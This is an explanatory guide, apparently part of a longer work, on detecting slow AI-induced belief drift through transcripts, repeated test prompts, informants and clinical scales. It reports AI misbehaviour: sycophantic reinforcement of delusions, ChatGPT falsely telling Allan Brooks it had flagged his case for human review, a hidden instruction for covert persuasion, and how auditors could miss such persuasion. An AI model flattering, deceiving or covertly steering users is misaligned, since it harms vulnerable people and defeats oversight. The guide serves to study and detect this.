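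Standards she wrote down earlier offer some protection. In January, she recorded that an experiment finding no difference in sleep would lower her credence to about 50 and that a newspaper column wouldn't change it. Suppose her credence fell to 60 after the assistant summarised a column calling the evidence thin. By her January standards, the column should have had no effect. If it fell after she read a careful experiment that found no difference, she did roughly what she had said she would. Her baseline answer about giving a child cough medicine on the assistant's word also gives her an earlier standard to compare against. It helps to set these standards early because she may not notice undue influence while it is happening, just as pilots have to plan for hypoxia in advance because they may feel perfectly capable once it begins.

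The earlier standards may be worse than the new ones. In January, the mother relied heavily on her niece and two teachers. If she spent the summer learning why a few striking cases are weak evidence, this improvement would look like a decline by her old standards. Similarly, a student who has taken a statistics course shouldn't defer to their former self about how to read a poll. A standard's age doesn't make it right, and comparing an old standard with a new one shows only what has changed.

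Her best option is to look for more basic standards that she accepted in January and still accepts. These presumably include that a summary should match the study it describes, that ignoring half the evidence is a mistake, and that people whose forecasts usually come true have better judgment than people whose forecasts don't. Her new distrust of anecdotes does well by these standards, while a new willingness to accept summaries without checking them does badly. She could also give a friend her January standards and her current ones on unsigned sheets, without saying which are older, and ask which the friend would want a doctor to use. The friend shouldn't be a heavy user of the same assistant, because the friend's standards may have changed in the same way.

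Values are harder to judge, because no forecast will settle them. In January, the mother gave a 3 out of 7 to a father reading his thirteen-year-old's messages in secret. If she now gives it a 5, each answer may fit the standards she held when she gave it. Rationally Speaking (2013), a philosophy blog, reports that Elga takes a similar view of preferences. On this view, a suspicious source isn't by itself a reason to give up a preference, but it often comes with a real reason, such as a conflict with something the person cares about more. The mother can look for such a conflict. If she still thinks her own mother was wrong to read her diary, she has a reason to reconsider the 5, wherever it came from.

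## Reading transcripts and testing the assistant from outside

To write a history of how the mother changed her mind, her friend needs the full text of the conversations. The assistant's own account isn't a reliable substitute, because an assistant may agree with whatever its user claims to remember. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes questions about plausible but false memories to check whether a model confirms things that aren't in its memory store. If the mother asks, "Didn't I always think the evidence was thin?", the assistant may say yes only because of how she worded the question.

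### Getting the full text

ChatGPT and Claude let users request a copy of their conversations from the settings menu. The mother should keep an unedited copy of this file. Exporting every few months is better than exporting once in September, since a chat she deletes in June will still be in the May file.

Even a recent export will probably lack deleted chats and any she held in a temporary or incognito mode. It also may not show which version of the model wrote each reply or what the memory summary contained on a given day. Without that day's summary, a reader can't tell whether the assistant mentioned trust between parent and child because of her question or an old note.

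Companies also give their models instructions that users don't see. In the basic-income experiment, Velez and colleagues used a hidden instruction to make the assistant argue against users' views. Another model checked whether each remark about basic income sounded natural, and if a closing paragraph sounded forced, the software removed it before the user saw it. A transcript of what those users read would show neither the instruction nor the deleted paragraphs.

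### What a second reader can record

The friend can code the transcript, which means sorting passages into categories she has defined in advance. The mother searches the file for "phone" and hands over every passage that turns up, with a few messages on either side, which keeps most of her private life out of what the friend reads. The friend shouldn't know how the mother's baseline answers changed, or she may find the pattern she expects.

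| Question | What the friend records |
|---|---|
| Who raised the view first? | The user, the assistant or unclear, with the date |
| How did the assistant respond to the user's view? | It challenged the view, asked a question, stayed neutral, left out an important objection or endorsed the view |
| Did the view deserve agreement? | Yes, no or disputed, decided before reading the reply |
| How certain did the user sound? | 0 to 10, judged only from the user's words |
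| What kind of question did the user ask? | Open ("What does the research show?"), leading ("Isn't the evidence thin?") or a request for a decision ("Should I buy it?") |

She needs the third question because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where the assistant endorses something it should have corrected or qualified. The paper sorts replies into seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. One type is omission, which is easy to miss because everything in the reply may be true. The friend might need the school nurse's help to notice that a reply ignored half the sleep research.

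To judge how certain the mother sounds, the friend reads her messages in random order with the dates removed, so that the friend doesn't see a decline just because she expects one. The friend then reads everything in chronological order to find out who raised each point first and whether the mother's questions became more leading.

Her counts also need a comparison, because an assistant that endorsed 24 of 30 remarks about phones may endorse that share of remarks about anything. She could code 30 remarks about school matters or work emails in the same way.

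A second friend should code the same passages separately, because many of these decisions are matters of judgment. Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each friend marks 20 of 30 replies as endorsements, and they agree on 24 replies, or 80 per cent. By chance alone they would agree on (2/3)² + (1/3)², or about 56 per cent. Kappa is therefore 0.55, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They should discuss the six replies they disagreed on and tighten their definitions before drawing conclusions.

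### Transcripts from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used this approach on a much larger scale. They coded 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the users belonged to a support group. All the transcripts showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had worked out how to travel faster than light.

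The team read samples of the transcripts, drew up 53 codes and narrowed them to 28 over several rounds. The codes covered sycophancy, romantic or friendly attachment, delusions, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. The team had too many messages to read, so an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored how well each message fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context.

To check the model, the researchers coded 560 of the judgments themselves, with three people on each. Agreement among the people was 0.613 on a version of kappa for several coders. Agreement between the model and the majority was 0.566, and the two matched 77.9 per cent of the time. Agreement was much lower on some codes, such as whether a chatbot had misrepresented its own abilities, where the model's agreement with people was only 0.08, barely better than chance. Two researchers also read all 133 messages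 that the model had flagged as expressing violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find passages for people to read. The mother's friend could also use software to find passages, but she should do the coding herself.

More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2 per cent it misrepresented itself as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. People who are already absorbed may be more likely to write such messages, so this doesn't show that the messages prolong conversations.

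The figure for sycophancy is hard to interpret because it includes replies that only restate what the user wrote, as a good counsellor might. The study had no comparison group of ordinary users. Its participants volunteered because they felt harmed, and the researchers excluded transcripts without signs of delusion. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an older model, and many people's records were incomplete. The results describe some severe cases, but they can't show how common such cases are or whether the same patterns predict harm in anyone else.

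Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's transcripts to study who influenced whom. They tested whether one side's delusional messages helped predict the other side's later ones, after accounting for the other side's own earlier messages. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional.

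This method can't prove that either side caused the other's beliefs, since something outside the conversation could have affected the user all along. Human coders also judged that about a third of the user messages the software labelled delusional were not. Still, the result suggests that a coder could also record whether the assistant ever took back something it had got wrong.

### Anthropic's study of ordinary use

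To get a sample that doesn't depend on volunteers, researchers need access to a company's data. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. It rated the risk to beliefs as severe when, for example, Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

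About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had a severe potential to distort beliefs. In 0.048 per cent, there was evidence that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because such a change may not show in the conversation. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought.

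These rates are per conversation, not per person. If severe cases occurred at random, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one. They probably cluster among a small number of users instead, but the study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show this or detect slow drift. A parent whose credence fell by two points a month might never have a conversation that looked worrying.

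Another reason for caution is that Anthropic supplied the data and its own models did the rating. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" passes even if the human chose "severe". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI quoted on Santa Clara University's ethics blog, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

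Some of this study's findings are unflattering, so it is not an obvious example. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other people can try them on their own transcripts, but nobody outside the company can check the original 1.5 million conversations.

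### Allan Brooks and the second chatbot

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Toronto-area recruiter, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his son showed him a video about it. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. Adler (2025) read the transcripts, over a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, he reports that ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn government agencies.

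Brooks had doubts throughout. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. He wrote to security experts and officials, but almost nobody answered. According to Michigan Public (2026), this silence first shook his certainty. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and it put the chance that any of it was true at close to zero. When he confronted ChatGPT, it eventually said the discovery wasn't real.

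Brooks wanted OpenAI to know what had happened. ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review, and a few hours later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the case for human attention. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found these messages so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability to do this. OpenAI confirmed to him that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

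Brooks's transcripts reliably record what ChatGPT wrote, including its false claim that it had filed a report. Anyone coding a transcript should therefore check its claims about the outside world against other sources.

A second AI model may not be a good independent check if it continues the same conversation. New York Times reporters gave Claude and another version of Gemini short excerpts from Brooks's conversation and asked them to write the next reply. Wherever they joined, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Gemini had probably helped Brooks because he described the whole scenario in a single message, so it had no earlier replies to stay consistent with. Starting a new conversation seems to have mattered more than switching to another company's model.

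A second model can also make the same mistakes as the first without any flattery. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), researchers had nine AI models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. If the average correlation between the errors of k models is r, they are worth about this many independent ones:

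effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Two models with the same correlation would be worth 1.44.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasting questions. At that level, two models provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones. This may be because companies train models on much of the same internet text and then adjust them in similar ways using people's ratings. Newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer.

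Disagreement from a second model is therefore more informative than agreement. A contradiction means at least one model is wrong and gives the mother something to investigate, while two models that agree may be repeating the same error. She should ask from an account with no history, without pasting in the old conversation or revealing what she thinks. If the question has to include an opinion, she could attribute it to someone else. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that models agree more with beliefs that users state as their own. She should also ask which studies support the answer and read at least one of them, because a real study is a more independent check than another chatbot.

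### Asking the same questions on a schedule

Transcripts show how the assistant answered her, but her own questions changed during the year. To find out whether the assistant changed too, she can ask it a fixed set of questions every three months, such as "What does research show about smartphones and twelve-year-olds' sleep?" She uses the same words each time and starts a new chat for each question. She asks from her own account, and her friend asks from a fresh one. The mother should pass on the replies without reading them, so that the test itself doesn't influence her.

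| Replies to the fresh account | Replies to her account | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to January's | Similar to January's | No detectable change on these questions |
| Different | Different in the same way | The company changed the model or its instructions, or new research came out |
| Similar to January's | Different | Her memory summary, settings or past chats affected the replies |

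Replies vary even when nothing has changed, so she should ask each question several times. Suppose the fresh account's replies mentioned lost sleep as a serious concern 8 times out of 10 in January and 3 times out of 10 in September. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 per cent of the time, so ten repeats are barely enough to detect even a large change.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show why it matters both when and how someone reaches the model. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, starting from 14 fixed opening messages, with another AI playing a user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They used both the ordinary ChatGPT website, from new accounts, and the interface for software developers. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions,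 through the developer interface as on the website. The mother should therefore test the same app she normally uses.

They also compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the developer interface with results that team member Sam Paech had obtained in August using the same 14 opening messages. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour such as pushing back. In October it was the other way round, although the model's name hadn't changed. Without a dated test, a user could easily mistake a change like this for a change in themselves.

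Organisations can run such tests on a much larger scale. Velez and colleagues propose that independent auditors watch for chatbots that start giving different, more political answers to the same prompts. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can in principle detect it. Velez and colleagues mention that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Auditors using almost any set of fixed prompts would have noticed that change.

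A subtler instruction would be harder to catch. In the basic-income experiment, the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. If auditors sent 20 prompts resembling those conversations, they would have a 50 per cent chance of seeing no mention of basic income, and they would need 87 prompts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Prompts about jobs and taxes would work better, but the auditors would first have to suspect the right subject. They would also need separate accounts to pose as supporters and opponents, because the assistant argued against whichever view the user held and might not argue either side with a blank account.

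### Agreement and personalisation

Testing an assistant with a neutral question from a fresh account can miss sycophancy, because the assistant has no user opinion to agree with and no personal details to use. To measure the effect of personal details, Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students and had five models answer requests for personal advice with and without that history. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable replies by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

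Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, counted only inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, it rose by about 7 percentage points when a matching profile of an invented user came directly before the question. It also rose after a conversation with a different invented user, but fell slightly after a long analytical text. Personal conversation may therefore make a model more agreeable even when it isn't about the person asking.

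The mother can detect some of this by testing from her own account, but a neutral question contains no opinion for the assistant to agree with. She can add pairs of questions that differ only in the opinion they express, such as "I think phones ruin children's sleep. Am I right?" and "I think phones are harmless for children's sleep. Am I right?" If the assistant says yes to both, it is following the stated opinion and not the evidence. Her friend should ask these from the fresh account, because the mother's own account might store the invented opinions as hers.

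These pairs are single questions, while Brooks's beliefs grew over thousands of messages. To get closer to the mother's real conversations, her friend can replay parts of them. Velez and colleagues similarly reran participants' old chats with the hidden instruction added, to predict how often the assistant would bring up basic income. The friend could remove the mother's opinions and worries from her questions about phones and put the neutral versions to the fresh account. For example, "Am I being overprotective? All his friends have one" might become "At what age do most children get a smartphone, and what are the risks?" If the replies to the neutral versions treat sleep as a much more serious concern than the replies she received, the way she asked, or what the assistant knew about her, may have shaped its answers. A change in the model could also explain the difference, so the friend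 should put the original questions to the fresh account on the same day.

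## Family, friends and clinicians as observers

A transcript shows what a mother typed to her assistant, but not that she now interrupts people who mention sleep research or no longer rings her sister about school matters. Someone who sees her every week may notice both. Psychologists use the term "informant" for a person who reports on someone they know. An informant's report is an independent record as long as the assistant doesn't help write it.

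### What friends judge well

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed a model in which people judge their own inner traits, such as anxiety, better than their friends do, because nobody else can observe their thoughts and feelings. In this model, friends are the better judges of traits that are very desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to see themselves clearly.

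Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings by four friends and up to four strangers. She also measured the traits in laboratory tasks to see whose ratings were accurate. In the anxiety task, described in her National Humanities Center essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), people told a stern-looking experimenter what they liked and disliked about their bodies in a speech, and coders looked for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity, and neither was more accurate about assertiveness or talkativeness.

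*Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, found that people and those close to them were about equally accurate overall in rating the person's daily behaviour. The study compared both sets of ratings with samples from a recorder that each person wore for four days. People were better at rating how much they argued, while those close to them were better at rating how often they went to class.

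Later tests support only part of the model. Hofer, Langmann and colleagues tested 175 young adults and found that they judged most of their own abilities better than others did. People who knew them were better at judging their verbal intelligence, and strangers who met them on a three-minute speed date were better at judging their spatial intelligence. How easily strangers could observe an ability, and how much it mattered to people's self-worth, didn't explain these differences. *Believing in one's abilities*, which reviews a series of such studies, reports that people often misjudged their own verbal intelligence while others judged it accurately. But people mostly knew more than others did about their own skill in handling emotions and relationships. Friends sometimes judge a person's abilities better than that person does, but it is hard to predict when.

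Drift can change a person's standards of evidence, and intellectual humility is probably the trait closest to those standards. *Development and validation of a multi-dimensional measure of intellectual humility* compared people's ratings of themselves with those of informants who had known them for 14 years on average. The correlation was 0.47 for modesty, 0.34 for open-mindedness, 0.29 for corrigibility (how people take correction) and 0.28 for engagement with other people's ideas. A correlation of 0.29 is so weak that if informants placed someone in the upper half for corrigibility, that person's own answers would match only about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An informant can therefore add something to what people report about themselves, although the figures don't show which side was right.

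All these studies compared different people, and none tested whether friends notice a gradual change in one person's beliefs. Vazire found that friends and family rated people more favorably than people rated themselves. If a bias like this is constant, it cancels out when ratings are compared over time, so informants may be better suited to measuring change than to measuring a trait once. For example, if a friend always rates the mother's open-mindedness two points too high, the difference between the January and September ratings will still be correct.

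Other people can't see how strongly someone holds a belief, so if the mother's credence fell from 85 to 60 and she never mentioned it, even her closest friend couldn't know. Friends are more likely to notice what Lopez-Lopez and colleagues call behavioural drift, which includes changes in how often she checks an answer and whom else she asks.

### Asking an informant

The mother should choose her informant in January, before anyone has a change to report or deny. Her sister keeps the charts of her answers and her friend has read her transcripts, so both may expect to see a change. A colleague she has lunch with most days would be a better choice. The colleague answers these questions about the past month in writing and can always reply "can't tell".

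| Question for the colleague | What a change might indicate |
|---|---|
| When someone disagrees with her, how often does she ask why? (0 = never, 10 = always) | Less or more interest in objections |
| When she states a fact, how often does she say where she got it? (0 to 10) | Different standards of evidence |
| Whom has she asked for advice about her son? | Fewer or different advisers |
| How sure does she sound about phones and sleep? (0 to 10) | A change in confidence, or just in how she talks |
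| How sure does she sound about children cycling to school? (0 to 10) | A general change in manner, since this is a control question |
| How likely would she say it is that phones harm most children's sleep? (0 to 100%) | How visible her credence is, when compared with her own answer |
| Is she sleeping less, seeing fewer people or neglecting things she used to enjoy? Give examples. | A problem that may need attention whatever she believes |

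The procedure has five steps:

1. The mother and the colleague agree in writing what will happen if the colleague reports a change.
2. The colleague answers alone, before they discuss any of the questions, and seals the answers. Two weeks later, the colleague answers again without looking back, which shows how much the ratings vary by themselves.
3. The colleague also answers the general questions about another workmate who rarely uses AI. If both people seem to have become more stubborn by September, the colleague may simply have become less patient.
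4. The colleague repeats all this in May, September and the following January, without rereading earlier answers. Asking only in September whether the mother has changed would rely on the colleague's memory of what she used to be like.
5. Someone else compares the answers and tells them both the result.

The agreement matters because feedback alone may not achieve much; Vazire writes that small doses have had little effect on how people see themselves. The mother might agree to answer her ten baseline questions before discussing the report if two of the 0-to-10 ratings move by at least three points, and by more than they did over the first two weeks. She will then listen to the colleague's examples without arguing, and for a month take questions about that subject to people or published sources. If the colleague reports serious loss of sleep or withdrawal from other people, she will see a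 doctor within a week, even if she feels fine. She also agrees not to ask the assistant whether the colleague is right.

### How informants go wrong

Friends may be too polite to report a change for the worse. In *Enhancing others through information selection* (2025), people chose information that would flatter someone likable or neutral, but not someone with objectionable traits. This bias disappeared when their goal was to provide accurate information. The experiments didn't involve friends observing each other for months, but they suggest it may help if the mother writes at the top of the form that she wants accurate answers.

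Conflict can have the opposite effect. If the mother and the colleague quarrel in August, the September ratings may be harsher, and the ratings of the other workmate won't reveal the reason. The colleague should note any falling-out on the form. A second informant who wasn't involved, such as a neighbour, makes it easier to tell a change in the mother from a change in the friendship.

An informant's own politics may affect what they see as drift. Someone who thinks phones are ruining childhood may take the mother's new view as a sign that the AI has influenced her, while someone who gave their own child a phone at ten may think she has corrected a mistake. Most of the questions therefore concern what she does, not whether she is right. She could also pick two informants who disagree about phones. If both report that she has stopped asking people why they disagree with her, their own views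 are unlikely to explain the reports.

An informant who uses the same assistant as the user may have changed in the same way and see nothing unusual in the user's new habits. Someone who rarely uses AI avoids this problem but may disapprove of AI and be too quick to blame it. Each informant should therefore record how much they use AI whenever they fill in the form.

### When people reject the warning

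An accurate observer can't help someone who won't listen. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, interviewed nine people from an online community who said they had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots. One theme was that users rejected the concerns of people around them, including family. Someone also described trying to get the chatbot "to help me analyze the spiral".

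According to *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), a summary of the same interviews, participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive joint projects. Some came to treat the chatbot as an intellectual authority. They reported lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships. A friend could have noticed some of this but might have mistaken the early stages for enthusiasm about a new project.

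The interviews record nine people's memories of a period when their judgment was poor, and the researchers didn't interview their families. The interviews can't show how often relatives notice a problem or how often a warning works. People who listened to an early warning might never have joined such a community.

Friends can also miss the problem. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man in upstate New York who believed that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI. His friends knew he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he believed in it. He had kept his plan secret because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down. A newspaper article about Allan Brooks, in which James recognised his own experience, changed his mind.

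James now helps moderate the Human Line, a support group of around 200 people that Brooks helped found. Some members have been through a spiral, and others are friends or relatives of someone who has. James values the group because its members disagree with him, which ChatGPT rarely did. He says people coming out of a spiral can see where it might have led by talking with members who feel they have lost someone to AI. Relatives can find these conversations upsetting, particularly when someone still speaks of their chatbot with reverence. But Dex, a moderator whose marriage ended after his wife began using ChatGPT to communicate with spirits, says relatives can also learn from them that the person in the spiral felt important and listened to.

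These accounts come from people who sought help, so they can't show what usually works, but they suggest asking what the person gets from the chatbot before disputing the person's beliefs. They are also a reason to agree on a procedure in January, when the mother has nothing to defend.

### Clinical scales for beliefs

Clinicians have long needed to measure how firmly patients hold beliefs that others consider false. *French version validation of the psychotic symptom rating scales (PSYRATS)* lists the six items on delusions in the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales. Two cover how often patients think about the belief and for how long. The others cover how convinced they are, how often the belief distresses them, how intense the distress is and how much it disrupts their lives.

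The trial *Cognitive behavioural treatment of insomnia in individuals with persistent persecutory delusions* describes the usual procedure. A clinician interviews the patient about the past week and scores each item from 0 to 4, but rates conviction as it is at the time of the interview. In *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience*, participants first summed up their belief in a sentence, such as "my neighbor is monitoring me through cameras in my home". This makes clear which belief the scores refer to.

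The scale is too coarse for ordinary changes of opinion. Any conviction from 50 to 99 per cent scores 3, so the mother would score 3 both in January, with a credence of 85 per cent, and in September, with a credence of 60 per cent. Thinking about a belief at least once a day scores 2 for preoccupation, and many parents would do that during an argument about phones.

The total, which runs from 0 to 24, can also hide a change in conviction. In the French study, conviction was only loosely related to its group of items. *Effect of applying nursing-based cognitive defusion techniques on mindful awareness* reports almost perfect agreement between raters, but a test-retest reliability of 0.70. At that reliability, one person's total would have to move by about 1.5 standard deviations to count as a reliable change under Jacobson and Truax's formula. *Symptom Dimensions of the Psychotic Symptom Rating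 Scales in Psychosis* notes that the items may not match the experiences of people outside clinical groups.

The Brown Assessment of Beliefs Scale, which the psychiatrist Jane Eisen and colleagues published in 1998, looks more closely at how someone holds a belief. The clinician identifies the patient's main belief and asks about the past week:

1. How convinced is the patient that the belief is true?
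2. What does the patient think other people make of it?
3. How does the patient explain any difference between their view and other people's?
4. Could anyone persuade the patient that it is wrong?
5. How actively does the patient try to disprove it?
6. Does the patient think it has a psychological cause?
7. Does the patient think that other people are taking special notice of them?

Clinicians score each answer from 0 to 4, and higher scores mean poorer insight. The total covers only the first six items. Clinicians classify a belief as delusional if the total is at least 18 and the patient is completely convinced of the belief.

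Some of these questions would also work for an ordinary opinion. A friend could ask the mother why she thinks the school nurse disagrees, and whether she has looked for evidence against her own view. The question about a psychological cause wouldn't work, because she could deny that her opinion of phones is a symptom without having poor insight.

Patients fill in the Beck Cognitive Insight Scale (Beck et al., 2004) themselves, rating their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 3. Nine measure self-reflectiveness, such as whether patients accept that they may have misunderstood their experiences, and six measure self-certainty, such as whether they always trust their own judgment. The overall score is the reflectiveness score minus the certainty score. It ranges from −18 to 27, and a low score suggests poor insight.

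This scale doesn't measure any particular belief, so the mother's score could stay the same even if her view of phones reversed. A rise in self-certainty might be worth noticing in someone whose assistant flatters them. But the mother would rate herself by her current standards, which may also have changed.

Researchers designed all three scales for people with mental illness. A normal score wouldn't show that the mother's judgment is unchanged, and a friend shouldn't use a high one to diagnose her.

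### The belief amplification account

Clinicians have also proposed that chatbots might worsen delusions through "bidirectional belief amplification" (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026, *Technological folie à deux*). A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree and to adapt to the conversation, treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply builds on that firmer statement, so it is likely to go further. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

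To test the idea, the researchers had one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot. The employee always began by mentioning that colleagues hadn't invited them to lunch. The employee's initial level of paranoia varied between conversations, and the chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message. The effect was slightly stronger from employee to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to employee (0.37).

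No human took part in the experiment, so it shows only that language models can amplify each other's paranoia when researchers assign them suitable roles. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe much of their proposal as speculative. Glickman and Sharot's experiments with faces are better evidence of a loop involving people, though they concerned slight biases in perception. The account also covers only beliefs that grow stronger through agreement, whereas the mother's belief grew weaker.

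Hospital records offer some support. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports on a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or about 1 in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64 per cent of these cases and had rarely set off new ones. Of the 28 patients, 61 per cent were having their first psychotic episode.

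The study covered one medical centre, and its rating system lacks clinical validation. Clinical records can also miss cases if clinicians don't ask about chatbots. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* points out that people in the early stages of psychosis may seek out AI companionship, so if a friend notices sudden heavy use, it might be a sign of illness rather than its cause.

### What clinicians should ask

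More than three-quarters of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who discussed using AI for mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). But clinicians may not know what to ask next. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America reports that many failed to ask how much patients used AI and in what pattern. *The Parallel Consultation* also notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't say what they told it.

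A judgmental question about AI use would make this worse. Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026) describes advice from Shaddy Saba and William Weeks in JAMA Psychiatry. Saba suggests therapists mention that many people use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, then ask whether the patient has done so. They can then ask what helped and what didn't, and invite the patient to bring their AI conversations to the session.

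Dohnány and colleagues list seven areas to cover with patients: how often they use a chatbot, how far they have personalised it, what sort of relationship they feel they have with it, whether they discuss symptoms with it, whether it has reinforced unusual beliefs, whether it has influenced decisions, and how they would manage without it. The question most relevant to slow changes in belief is "Has the chatbot confirmed unusual experiences or beliefs that others have questioned?" A patient can answer it only if others have questioned the belief and the patient remembers that they did.

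*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) groups its questions under AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. The questions cover how patients decide whether AI advice is trustworthy, and whether AI has ever responded to their beliefs differently from the way other people did. Clinicians can ask about benefits as well as harms, and any sign of danger calls for a standard psychiatric assessment.

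Harm may develop gradually, so a single conversation may not reveal it. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that researchers should examine whole conversations instead of only the chatbot's last reply, and should follow the user as well as the text. Two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, so a transcript can't reliably show how someone is doing. After a conversation, researchers would ask how certain the person feels, whether they would still consider contrary evidence, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would also find out how the person slept that night and what they did afterwards. A partner may be able to answer those last two questions better than any software.

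*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends teaching relatives early warning signs, such as social withdrawal, and involving them in safety planning. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests that clinicians discuss with patients a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis.

None of these proposals comes with evidence that it detects changing beliefs or prevents harm. Hudon and colleagues say that nobody has validated their framework, and Morrin's paper sets out a research agenda. The simulations tested the amplification account but not the seven areas of questioning that accompany it.

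A clinician's notes could still be a useful baseline. Hudon and colleagues consider "uses ChatGPT" too vague for a medical record. Their example entry records the hours of use, the purpose, and whether the patient reports any AI-related change in important beliefs or decisions. If the mother's doctor wrote such a note in January without an AI's help, it would be a dated record that neither the mother nor her AI assistant could revise.

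## What research on cults and coercive control shows

Psychiatrists and sociologists have studied people whose thinking changed, often without their noticing at the time, under the influence of a religious group or a controlling partner. Their work describes behaviour that outsiders can observe while the change is happening. Researchers have also long disputed how far to trust people's accounts of such influence once they have escaped it. The same doubt applies to anyone who tries to explain, months later, how an AI assistant affected their views.

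### Three models of cult influence

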